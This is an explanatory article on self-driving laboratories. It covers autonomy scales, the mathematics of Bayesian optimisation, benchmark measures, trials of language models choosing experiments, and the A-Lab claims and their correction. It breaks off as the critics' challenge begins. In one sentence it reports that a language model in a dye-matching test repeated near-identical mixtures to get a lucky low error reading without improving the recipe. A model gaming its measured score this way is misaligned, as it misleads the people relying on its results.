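# AI systems gathering their own empirical data through automated laboratories, robots and sensors

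## What does it mean for an AI system to gather its own data?

An AI system gathers its own empirical data when it uses equipment such as laboratory instruments, robots and sensors to obtain facts about the physical world that no person had recorded before. Most AI systems do not do this. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and related models also learn from pictures. People made most of that material, so what the model learns about chemistry or biology is largely what people had already discovered and written down.

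*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) gives 1988 as the date of the first published example of a laboratory optimising a chemical reaction by itself. A robot arm moved the materials, an instrument tracked the reaction by measuring how much light it absorbed, and software adjusted the quantities and times. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives 1990 as the year an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly, presumably because King does not count the earlier software as AI. King's group later built two "robot scientists", Adam for yeast genetics and Eve for drug discovery.

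### What the written record leaves out

If nobody has ever heated two particular powders together at 900 °C, no document contains the result, and a model can only estimate it from similar cases. Many experiments that people did run are also missing from the literature. A chemist who tests ten solvents and finds one that works will often publish that result and leave the other nine in a notebook. Those nine would be useful because they show which solvents aren't worth testing again. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system that stores its failed runs alongside its successes for this reason.

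Skill is even harder to learn from a text. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced chemists and biologists respond to shades of colour, the texture of a reacting mixture and the resistance of a liquid in a pipette. This feel for the work lets them carry on when conditions differ from the protocol, but little of it is written down.

### Observing, experimenting and acting

There are three ways to get data that existing records lack. The first is to observe, which means recording what happens anyway, such as the temperature in a garden every morning. The second is to experiment, which means changing something to see the effect, as when someone moves one of two identical houseplants to a sunnier window and waters both alike. The third is to act and learn from the outcome, as a child on a bicycle does by using each wobble to correct the next push of the pedals.

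Observation takes little effort, but it seldom separates a cause from a coincidence. A plant in the sun may also get more water, so observation alone may not show which one helped it grow. An experiment can separate the two if whoever runs it holds the other conditions steady. Learning by acting instead produces better performance by the learner, whether or not anyone also learns a fact they can record.

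Experimenting and acting share a loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes it as inferring a next step, taking it, observing the result and adjusting the step after that, and calls it "easy to draw and hard to validate". A machine can still do one without the other. In most automated laboratories, as Chen and colleagues observe, the thousandth titration (the slow addition of one liquid to another until a reaction is complete) goes no better than the first. The laboratory has learned about the chemicals but not how to handle them better. Broadly, sensor networks observe, automated laboratories experiment, and robots that practise a movement act and learn from the outcome.

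### Kinds of automated laboratory

In laboratory automation, software-controlled equipment performs steps of an experiment. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, complain that people often confuse automation with autonomy. A machine that pipettes thousands of samples overnight is automated, but a person has decided what goes into each one. A cloud laboratory is also an automated facility, but its customers decide which experiments it runs. They submit an experiment as code over the internet and receive the data.

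King sorts scientific AI into four classes:

- An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research in many steps on a computer, and need not touch the physical world.
- A self-driving laboratory selects, executes and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined domain.
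- An AI scientist combines background knowledge, the forming of hypotheses, the design and execution of experiments, interpretation and the revision of its hypotheses, with a stated degree of autonomy.

The last two classes, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists, differ in whether the system has to form and test hypotheses. A self-driving laboratory can find the temperature that gives the most product without explaining why, whereas an AI scientist should propose an explanation and look for an experiment that would refute it. King also allows an AI scientist to run its experiments on a computer, so a system with that label may not produce new physical data. Others use the terms more loosely, and Tobias and Wahab found "robot scientist", "AI scientist" and "self-driving lab" applied to the same systems.

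### From a four-step cycle to seven tasks

Chemists often describe their routine as a cycle of design, make, test and analyse. They decide which compound or condition to try, make the sample, and then test it. Testing includes characterisation, which means measuring what the sample is and what properties it has. They analyse the readings to reach a conclusion, which they use in the next design. Biologists who engineer organisms follow much the same cycle but call it design, build, test, learn. When the result of one round determines the next without a person deciding in between, the cycle is a closed loop.

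Software can take over a single step of this cycle. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that handles only the step from analysis to design. In a trial on real equipment, the agent compared oxidants, which are chemicals that take electrons from other chemicals. It ordered the measurements, flagged samples that the equipment had failed to transfer, and identified the best oxidant and the best amount of it. An independent analysis gave the same ranking. Researchers had approved the trial's limits in advance, and the agent could not change them or send commands directly to the instrument.

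The four steps leave out a good deal of what a laboratory depends on. Somebody chose the problem before the first design, and somebody built the instrument and keeps it running. A fuller count has seven tasks:

1. Setting the goal: a machine would have to judge which unanswered question deserves the time and materials.
2. Defining the search space, the set of experiments open to the system: a machine would have to work out which ingredients, conditions and procedures are worth considering, including some that its designers never thought of.
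3. Choosing the experiment: a machine needs a rule that turns the results so far into the next thing to try, and Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, already supplies one.
4. Carrying it out: a machine needs equipment that handles the material reliably and recovers when a tube clogs or a vial falls over.
5. Interpreting and checking the result: a machine would have to turn raw readings into a finding, and to tell a wrong idea from a faulty measurement.
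6. Upkeep and supply: machines would have to clean, repair, recalibrate and restock the laboratory.
7. Building the equipment: machines would have to design, manufacture and install the instruments and robots.

### A robot that mixes dyes

Colour matching is a common practice problem for self-driving laboratories. It is cheap and harmless, but the system still has to propose, make and measure each sample. *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling with Browser-Based Remote Supervision and Closed-Loop Experimental Design* (Ayeche, Sid and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for a particular grass green in October 2026, using food colouring, water, a pipetting robot and a smartphone camera.

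People set the goal and defined the search space. They picked the green and required a match within 1.1 on a standard scale of colour difference, where 0 means identical. Each mixture had ten equal units divided among red, yellow, blue and water, with at most five units of any one, which allowed 146 recipes. *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes a similar machine with three dyes, where the user defines the search space before a run by supplying a file that lists every candidate mixture.

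Software chose the recipes. It spread the first six across the search space, but all six contained red, so they were far from green, and the best scored 43.0. Bayesian optimisation then chose 18 more and lowered the best score to 1.6. A robot did the pipetting, but the run needed intervention twice, once after an interrupted preparation and once when the camera's sampling area had shifted.

No mixture met the tolerance. The recipe that had defined the target came up again as the twelfth trial and scored 3.6, worse than the best recipe, which had one unit more of blue and one less of water. Something had changed between the first measurement and the search, and the data do not show whether it was the light, the camera or the preparation. The software computed every score correctly and found a recipe that suited the changed conditions, but Ayeche and colleagues had to interpret the results.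 They concluded that unstable measurement and preparation, rather than the search method, had limited the accuracy.

For upkeep, an older machine went further. At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, added a robot whose pumps refill the dye reservoirs from larger vessels. Their longest run mixed 128 colours in 8 hours and 12 minutes and completed 387 commands without human help. The larger vessels still need filling, and people built all the equipment. The refilling robot was the Argonne group's own design, while Ayeche and colleagues converted a consumer 3D printer into a pipetting robot for about US$1,400. (They ran the grass green search on a faster commercial model.)

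Such a dye mixer is fully autonomous in choosing recipes, mostly autonomous in pipetting, half autonomous in measurement, and dependent on people for nearly everything else. These tasks can be automated separately because they require different technologies. If a student mixed the software's proposed recipes by hand, the choice of recipe would still be fully autonomous, but people would be doing the other six tasks. A cloud laboratory, by contrast, automates the execution of experiments that a customer has chosen.

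### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have nonetheless tried to grade whole laboratories with one number, usually by adapting the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. King's version has six levels, with a description of what people still do at each.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches that a person requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
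| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model within a fixed question and search space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
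| 4: research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses and tests them within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process itself |

The dye mixer belongs at Level 3. The levels measure human intervention, not quality. King notes that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

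Researchers who use such scales disagree on the grades. Tobias and Wahab place A-Lab, a California laboratory that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4, as does *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026). *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) treats it as an example of Level 5, free of human supervision, which is hard to reconcile with A-Lab receiving its target compounds as an input. Tobias and Wahab put the mobile robot chemist, a robot that moves around an ordinary laboratory and operates its instruments, at Level 3, but *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at Level 4. The same level can also mean different things on different scales. King's Level 3 is a closed loop, while Fox and Martens use Level 3 for a cloud laboratory in which people still direct the strategy.

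Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy because it hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. Tobias and Wahab prefer to grade hardware and software separately, and to grade the software by who sets the search space and who selects the experiments. Another alternative is to grade each task separately. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model, did this for its own research and found high autonomy in running experiments but only partial autonomy in designing the model's architecture.

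These scales give little weight to who builds and maintains the laboratory. At the top level that Tobias and Wahab describe, which no laboratory has reached, people still do the maintenance and replenish supplies. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, which adapts the car scale to biology, holds that relying on outside reagents and instruments does not reduce autonomy. This convention is reasonable for comparing laboratories, since human scientists also buy their glassware, but it means that a laboratory could earn the highest grade while people still built, supplied and repaired everything in it.

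## How does a self-driving laboratory choose its next experiment?

Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted method for choosing experiments in self-driving laboratories, according to Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*. It uses all the results so far to pick each trial. Some groups use genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning instead. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends Bayesian optimisation when each trial takes minutes or hours and there are fewer than 20 quantities to adjust.

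A chemist who can set the temperature, the reaction time and the amount of catalyst to 20 values each has 8,000 possible experiments. At one hour per experiment, a machine would need eleven months to run them all. Bayesian optimisation aims to find very good settings in a few dozen experiments. It has to balance exploitation (testing close to the best result so far) with exploration (testing where the laboratory has little data). Exploration often gives poor results, but without it the search can get stuck on a mediocre recipe.

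The method needs a surrogate model, which predicts the result of any untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is, and an acquisition function, which turns each prediction into a score. The loop runs as follows:

1. Run a few trials spread across the search space.
2. Fit the surrogate model to the results.
3. Score the untried candidates with the acquisition function.
4. Run the candidate with the highest score.
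5. Add its result to the data and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when a result meets the target or the budget of experiments runs out.

### The surrogate model

The first trials can't depend on earlier results, so the software picks them at random or spaces them out. A common way to space them is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal intervals and takes one sample from every interval.

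The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It predicts a bell curve of likely results for every possible experiment and assumes that similar conditions give similar results. If a reaction at 80 °C gives a high yield (the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum), the model raises its prediction a lot for 85 °C but only a little for 100 °C. The bell curves also become narrow for temperatures near 80 °C and stay wide for those further away.

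In symbols, as *A Survey of Open Source Automation Tools for Data Science Predictions* (2022) sets it out, the starting assumption is

f ~ GP(μ₀, k)

where f is the unknown function that links conditions to results, μ₀ is the result expected before any data, and k is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the results of two experiments go together. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

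Here s is the uncertainty before any data, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which results remain similar. After one exact measurement y₁ at x₁, the prediction at another point x has the mean and standard deviation

μ(x) = μ₀ + r(y₁ − μ₀)

σ(x) = s√(1 − r²)

where r = k(x, x₁)/s² is the correlation between the two points. Suppose that the model starts with an expected yield of 50% everywhere, an uncertainty of 10 points and a length scale of 10 °C, and that the reaction at 80 °C then gives 60%. At 85 °C the correlation is 0.88, so the model predicts 58.8% with a standard deviation of 4.7. At 100 °C the correlation is only 0.14, and the prediction is 51.4% with a standard deviation of 9.9, almost as if there had been no measurement.

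With many measurements, the same calculation uses matrices:

μ(x) = μ₀ + kₓᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹(y − μ₀)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹kₓ

The vector y holds the results so far, kₓ holds the kernel values between x and each tested point, K holds the kernel values among the tested points, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The software usually estimates s, ℓ and τ from the data.

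Chemists can also build what they already know into the kernel. Solvents have no obvious distance between them, as temperatures do. Lee and colleagues describe a program named Gryffin that compares categories such as solvents by their physical and chemical properties, so that a result in one solvent affects the predictions for similar ones. Other groups put their knowledge into μ₀, the starting prediction. In one search for nickel-titanium alloys, researchers used a thermodynamic model for μ₀ instead of a constant.

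### Scoring the candidates

Once the Gaussian process has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each candidate, the common acquisition functions need nothing else from it, as *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) points out. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, f\*, where any result below f\* counts as zero improvement:

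EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f\*)] = (μ(x) − f\*)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f\*)/σ(x)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. *Budgeted Batch Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Batch Sizes* (2017) traces this function to work by Mockus and colleagues in 1978 and Jones and colleagues in 1998.

The upper confidence bound, in the form that *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

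UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The weight β is a setting. A higher value makes the search more exploratory.

These two functions can rank candidates differently. Suppose the best yield so far is 60%, and the laboratory must choose between candidates A and B. The table uses β = 2.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 62 | 55 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of beating 60% | 84% | 31% |
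| Average gain if it does | 2.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Expected improvement | 2.17 | 1.98 |
| Upper confidence bound | 66 | 75 |

For A, z is 1 and the expected improvement is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17. For B, z is −0.5 and the expected improvement is −5 × 0.309 + 10 × 0.352 = 1.98. Expected improvement therefore selects A, which will probably beat the record by a small amount. The upper confidence bound selects B by a wide margin, because it scores each candidate on a favourable result, two standard deviations above the prediction. B will probably fail to beat 60%, but it has about a 7% chance of exceeding 70%, while A has almost none.

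A laboratory with one experiment left would do better with A in most cases. With thirty left, B may be a better choice than its expected improvement score indicates, because that score measures only the gain from the next trial, not what a failed trial would reveal about the region around B. The choice is also sensitive to the settings. If β were below 0.875, the upper confidence bound would select A as well, and if the standard deviation of B were 11 instead of 10, expected improvement would select B.

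Suppose the laboratory runs B and gets 48%. The software refits the model with this result, which lowers the predictions for conditions similar to B and makes them more certain. Both functions would then give those conditions lower scores, and the laboratory would probably run A next.

### Measuring the acceleration

To find out how much this helps, researchers compare it with a simpler way of choosing experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, review such comparisons and define two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments that the simpler method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number that the optimiser needs:

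AF = n(reference) / n(optimiser)

The enhancement factor instead compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

EF = y(optimiser) / y(reference)

Random selection is the most common baseline, partly because its progress is predictable. If F(y) is the share of the search space with results no better than y, the median best result after n random trials is the y for which F(y)ⁿ = ½. Random selection needs 69 trials for an even chance of finding at least one result in the top 1% of the space, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ ½. An optimiser with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

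The median acceleration factor in the review is six, and the values range from 1.3 to 100. Searches with more variables tended to have higher factors, presumably because random trials cover a large space thinly. The review's summary describes the median as six times faster than random sampling, which is slightly too simple because the 33 factors in its table also include comparisons with grids, human researchers and other algorithms. Only seven of the factors are labeled "experimental". The rest come from simulations or replays of old datasets, where equipment failures such as clogged tubes can't spoil a run. Cases where the method didn't help may also go unpublished. The review's search for self-driving laboratories found 111 studies, and only 40% of them reported any benchmark.

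The choice of baseline can change the acceleration factor severalfold. One laboratory tested the toughness of small structures with four adjustable dimensions. Its grid search tested each of 600 designs three times. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best result on the grid, but 56 when the target was the best result that Bayesian optimisation had found within a time budget. Although the optimiser saved many experiments, the structures it found were not much tougher, with an enhancement factor of only 1.2.

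Some acceleration factors leave out the experiments that made the search possible. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, first ran 150 experiments chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. The optimiser then beat the best of them in four rounds, and the table lists an acceleration factor of 37.5 (150 divided by 4). But those 150 experiments had also trained the optimiser's surrogate model, so the laboratory ran more experiments in total than the baseline. Adesiji and colleagues note more generally that benchmarks often leave out the trials that researchers ran to set the limits of the search space or to develop the laboratory.

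Human experts are harder to beat than random choice. In a test with 50 chemists and a reaction with ten variables, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the optimiser's over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists did. On an easier problem with temperature as the only variable, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed ten, which is the speed-up of 1.3 at the bottom of the range.

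The advantage over random search also shrinks in long campaigns. Adesiji and colleagues found that the enhancement factor usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random search eventually finds good results too. Noise delays the peak, especially where good results occupy a small part of the space.

### A language model in place of the optimiser

A language model can also choose experiments. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared one with Bayesian optimisation on the same dye-mixing robot. The robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to a total of 250 microlitres, and a plate reader measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match the readings of a target mixture. Each method made one attempt at each of three targets, with 48 mixtures per attempt.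 All six attempts ran without human intervention and took about four hours each.

The Bayesian optimiser began with 12 random mixtures and selected the other 36 by a version of expected improvement. The language model, Claude Opus 5, received the earlier results and could write and run Python code before proposing the next mixture. Its instructions called the quantities x and y and did not mention dyes, so that it could not rely on knowledge of how colours mix.

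The best mixtures from the six campaigns had an average error of 0.00995 in optical density, a logarithmic measure of light absorption. Five of the six matched the target to within the plate reader's measurement error.

| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed, Claude Opus 5 | Lowest error, Bayesian optimisation | Lowest error, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
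| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The language model matched every target sooner, although Bayesian optimisation eventually got closer to target 2. The language model took 19 seconds on average to choose a mixture and the optimiser took 16, which hardly mattered because the robot took four and a half minutes to make and measure each one. The language model cost US$20.83 for its three campaigns.

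Much of the difference on the first two targets comes from how the searches began. The optimiser began with 12 random mixtures. The language model began with five, one with equal amounts of every liquid and one of each pure liquid, which is an efficient way to learn what each ingredient does. Excluding these opening trials, the optimiser needed 9 and 22 mixtures for the first two targets, and the language model needed 5 and 18. A better opening would probably have helped the optimiser, but its failure on target 3 is harder to explain this way. The language model also fitted curves that level off at high concentrations, as the plate reader's measurements did, whereas the optimiser used a general-purpose kernel. Each method ran only one campaign per target, so luck may explain some of the gap, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments.

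Results from other laboratories are less favourable to language models. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the measured results before giving them to a language model. The model's performance barely changed, which suggests that it had been choosing experiments using its prior knowledge of chemistry rather than the data. The paper also cites a catalyst search with 25 variables, in which a language model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The dye test could not reveal reliance on prior knowledge because its instructions hid the subject. It was also a much easier problem, with four ingredients rather than 25 variables.

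### La Agente Óptima

Some groups let a language model pick the experiments directly, as when GPT-5 directed a cloud laboratory. Müller and colleagues instead use one mainly to set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation. Their system, La Agente Óptima, takes a goal in ordinary language, writes a program that runs the optimisation loop, and hands control back to the language model when something needs interpretation. It can also propose an experiment itself.

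Its longest physical test was in flow chemistry, where ingredients react as pumps push them through a narrow tube. The reaction used light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule. Seven variables could change: the identity and amount of both the light-absorbing catalyst and the oxidant, the amount of the reagent that supplies the fluorine, the time in the reactor and the light intensity. A human operator supplied the available chemicals and the search space. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the language model found in the equipment's description that the lamp had only five settings and limited the search to those.

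The language model first chose six varied experiments, the best of which yielded 30.0%. Bayesian optimisation then selected 14 that balanced yield against a "green score" for using less material and light, and the best yield rose to 48.5%. When the operator changed the objective to yield alone, La Agente Óptima reused the 20 results, and three more experiments brought the yield to 58.8%. The 23 experiments took five days and eight hours, and the equipment was in use for 34 of those hours. Three further runs, not counted in the 23, failed during analysis.

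The agent's campaign cost less than a human-directed campaign on the same equipment but achieved a lower yield. The human-directed campaign reached 70.9% after 50 experiments, and had reached 63.9% when its spending on consumables matched the agent's total. The agent devoted only three experiments to yield alone, which probably lowered its final yield. It used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less overall, even though the language model's fees of about US$110 exceeded the cost of the chemistry. Only two of its experiments produced nothing, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign. Both campaigns used Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison measures the effect of having a language model rather than a person as supervisor, not the benefit of the optimiser.

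### What the optimiser cannot do

Bayesian optimisation searches only the space it is given. In the grass green search, the software would not have added a fourth dye, however many trials it ran. Some variants, such as the one in *Unbounded Bayesian Optimization via Regularization* (2015), can search beyond the initial range of a variable such as temperature, but they can't add new variables.

A search space can also include experiments that are impossible to run. Lee and colleagues describe alloy searches in which the software treats the proportion of each metal as an independent variable and so proposes impossible compositions. People prevent this by building in rules. For instance, Qin and colleagues let the optimiser set only the volumes of the three dyes and filled the remaining volume with water. In one of La Agente Óptima's computer-only tests, the language model identified that most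 combinations in a search for porous crystals could not be assembled, and replaced the search space with a list of compatible parts. Without that change, the optimiser would have kept sampling the original space.

The optimiser also cannot check whether the number it is set to improve represents what people want. In the dye test, the two methods matched target 2 with mixtures of visibly different colours, because the plate reader measured only three wavelengths and the mixtures absorbed about the same amount of light at each. The language model did no better. After concluding that the remaining error was noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading, which could lower the recorded error without improving the recipe. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator, not the optimiser, decided that yield mattered more than the green score.

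Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that an optimisation result supports the claim that a laboratory met its target under specified conditions, but does not by itself establish that the result is new, that it reveals a general mechanism or that the product is ready for use.

Faulty instruments are another problem, because the surrogate model treats every reading as information about the experiment. Its noise term allows for random error, which tends to average out over many trials, but not for a fault that pushes readings in one direction. La Agente Óptima encountered this problem with a robot that mixes liquids and photographs the droplets. The task was to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met the surface at an angle within 1° of 65°. The program recorded every failed trial as 180°, the worst possible value. The first failure was a mixture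 with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not prepare from its stock solutions, and the optimiser's next eight suggested mixtures all contained less than 20% ethanol.

Later, measurements of two mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol failed, this time because a backlight had moved slightly and the image software could not find the edge of the droplet. These mixtures were close to the best so far, but the program recorded 180° for them as well, which steered the search away from that region. The paper's abstract credits the agent with identifying the measurement failure. According to the main text, the experimentalist found the displaced light and did not tell the agent. The agent later worked out from the results that failed measurements should count as missing data.

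The agent then restarted the search with the 18 valid results. The best angle improved from an initial 71.4° to 68.1°, and a final experiment chosen by the language model itself gave 67.8°, still outside the target. The agent concluded that the two liquids probably could not reach 65° and recommended a different formulation. An optimiser alone would have kept proposing mixtures of ethanol and detergent.

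A language model can sometimes check a measurement if it has access to the raw data. The first flow-chemistry experiment reported a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant that the reaction had failed or that the analysis had missed the product. The optimiser had received only the yield, but the language model could examine the original spectrum. When the operator asked it to investigate, it found no peak where the product should have been, so the zero was probably correct.

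## What have self-driving laboratories found, and have the claims held up?

Researchers using self-driving laboratories have reported better catalysts, brighter light emitters and dozens of inorganic powders. Most of their claims are that a measured quantity, such as brightness, improved. Others are that the laboratory made a substance new to science, and the most prominent of these needed a long correction.

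### Campaigns that improved a measurement

In 2020 Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that their mobile robotic chemist had spent eight days searching for a mixture that releases hydrogen from water under light. The researchers chose the ingredients, a Bayesian optimisation algorithm set the amounts, and the robot ran 688 experiments in a search space with ten variables. The best mixture was about six times as active as the starting ones.

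Lee and colleagues classify the Liverpool machine as a station-based laboratory, in which robots carry samples between separate instruments. This kind of laboratory is easier to extend than a compact machine built for one type of reaction, but it needs more elaborate robots and software, and better error recovery.

Five laboratories around the world shared a search for organic laser materials, which are carbon-based molecules that amplify light. Cloud software planned the experiments, and the laboratories could work at different times. In *Science* in 2024, the team reported 21 new materials that it considered state of the art. It also made larger amounts and confirmed the light emission in a thin-film device. This was a useful check because a material can do well in a quick screening measurement but perform poorly in a device.

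A platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Nature* in 2025, searched for electrocatalysts (materials that speed up reactions at an electrode) for a fuel cell that runs on formate, a salt of formic acid. In three months it explored more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. A catalyst also scores better on this measure if it contains less precious metal, so the power itself did not necessarily increase 9.3 times.

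PoLARIS, at North Carolina State University, is faster because it works with tiny droplets. It makes nanoplatelets, flat crystals billionths of a metre thick, from lead-free ingredients. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the researchers selected the starting chemicals and set the goal of the brightest light emission, while the software varied the amounts, temperature and reaction time. Each recipe became a droplet flowing through the machine, and instruments measured the droplet's optical properties before the software chose the next recipe.

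In one campaign, a self-driving laboratory ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. The group published the work in May 2026 and also used the laboratory to study how the ingredients react with one another. The university calls the resulting nanoplatelets best in class, but its announcement gives no figure for their brightness and mentions no test by an outside laboratory.

### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, a powder-making laboratory in Berkeley, was built to make compounds that existed only as predictions in a database. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. For 52 of the targets, they knew of no earlier report of anyone making the compound.

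*Nature* has since corrected the paper, including its title. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) now claims that the laboratory made 36 of 57 target compounds, and no longer calls them novel.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal properties. If a crystal's calculated energy is lower than that of any combination of other compounds with the same elements in the same proportions, it should not break down into them, and chemists should be able to make it. The researchers took crystals that were stable by this test, or very nearly so, and that the database labelled "theoretical", meaning that they do not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals with about 200,000 entries.

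The researchers then removed compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 should be stable in air. The researchers chose 57 of these whose ingredients they could readily get. The screening program can run by itself, but people set its criteria and made the final selection by hand.

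Software planned each recipe by comparing the target with known compounds in a collection of 33,343 published procedures and copying the ingredients used to make the most similar ones. It proposed up to five recipes per target. A separate model, trained on published heating data, suggested the temperature.

Machines weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and dried the mixture. Robot arms carried the samples to one of four furnaces, which held them at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the samples cooled, the machines ground them and measured each with X-rays for eight minutes. Software then estimated how much of the powder was the target compound.

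If no recipe gave more than 50% of the target, a program called ARROWS3 designed new ones. It relies on the idea that solid powders usually react two at a time and form intermediate compounds. Some intermediates are so stable that they have little tendency to react further. For the target CaFe₂P₂O₉, the early recipes formed two intermediates that would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom by turning into the target. ARROWS3 found a route through another intermediate that would release 77, and the yield rose by about 70%.

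A-Lab recorded 88 pairwise reactions. When a new recipe led to intermediates that had already failed, the program could skip the remaining experiments on that recipe. This cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%, depending on the target.

The closed loop contributed less than the literature did. Recipes modelled on published ones produced 30 of the 36 compounds in the corrected count. ARROWS3, the algorithm that ran the closed loop, improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had not formed with those recipes.

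People loaded the powders, vials and crucibles before a campaign, cleaned the X-ray sample holders and dealt with hardware faults, which affected about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half. They also analysed X-ray patterns by hand when the automatic analysis gave a poor match.

### What an X-ray pattern can and cannot show

In a crystal, the same arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction, so the atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. Each layer reflects a little of an X-ray beam. At most angles the reflections from successive layers are out of step and cancel, but at certain angles they reinforce one another, and the detector records a peak. Bragg's law gives the angles:

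λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Instruments usually report 2θ, the angle by which the beam changes direction. A powder contains crystals facing every direction, so a single scan picks up the peaks from every set of layers.

The positions of the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern show the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms are where, because an atom with more electrons scatters X-rays more strongly. If two compounds have similar atoms arranged in the same way, their patterns can be almost identical. A mixture gives the patterns of all its ingredients on top of one another.

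Chemists commonly interpret such a pattern by Rietveld refinement. They propose a crystal structure, or a mixture of several, and software calculates the pattern it should produce. The software then adjusts details such as the size of the repeating unit and the proportion of each compound until the calculated curve matches the measured one as closely as possible.

The refinement tests only the structures that someone has proposed, so a good match does not rule out a different structure that would match equally well. Complicated structures are also easier to match because they have more adjustable numbers and can fit almost any data. The software scores the match by total error, in which a slightly wrong peak shape may count as much as a missing peak. A chemist would consider the missing peak much worse, since it can disprove the structure.

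A-Lab automated both parts of this work. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the compounds in the powder by a vote among 100 variants of itself. Another program then did the refinement. Because the software had no measured patterns of the targets, it used patterns simulated from their predicted structures.

### Known compounds counted as new

Chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton University and Robert Palgrave at University College London soon challenged the results. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

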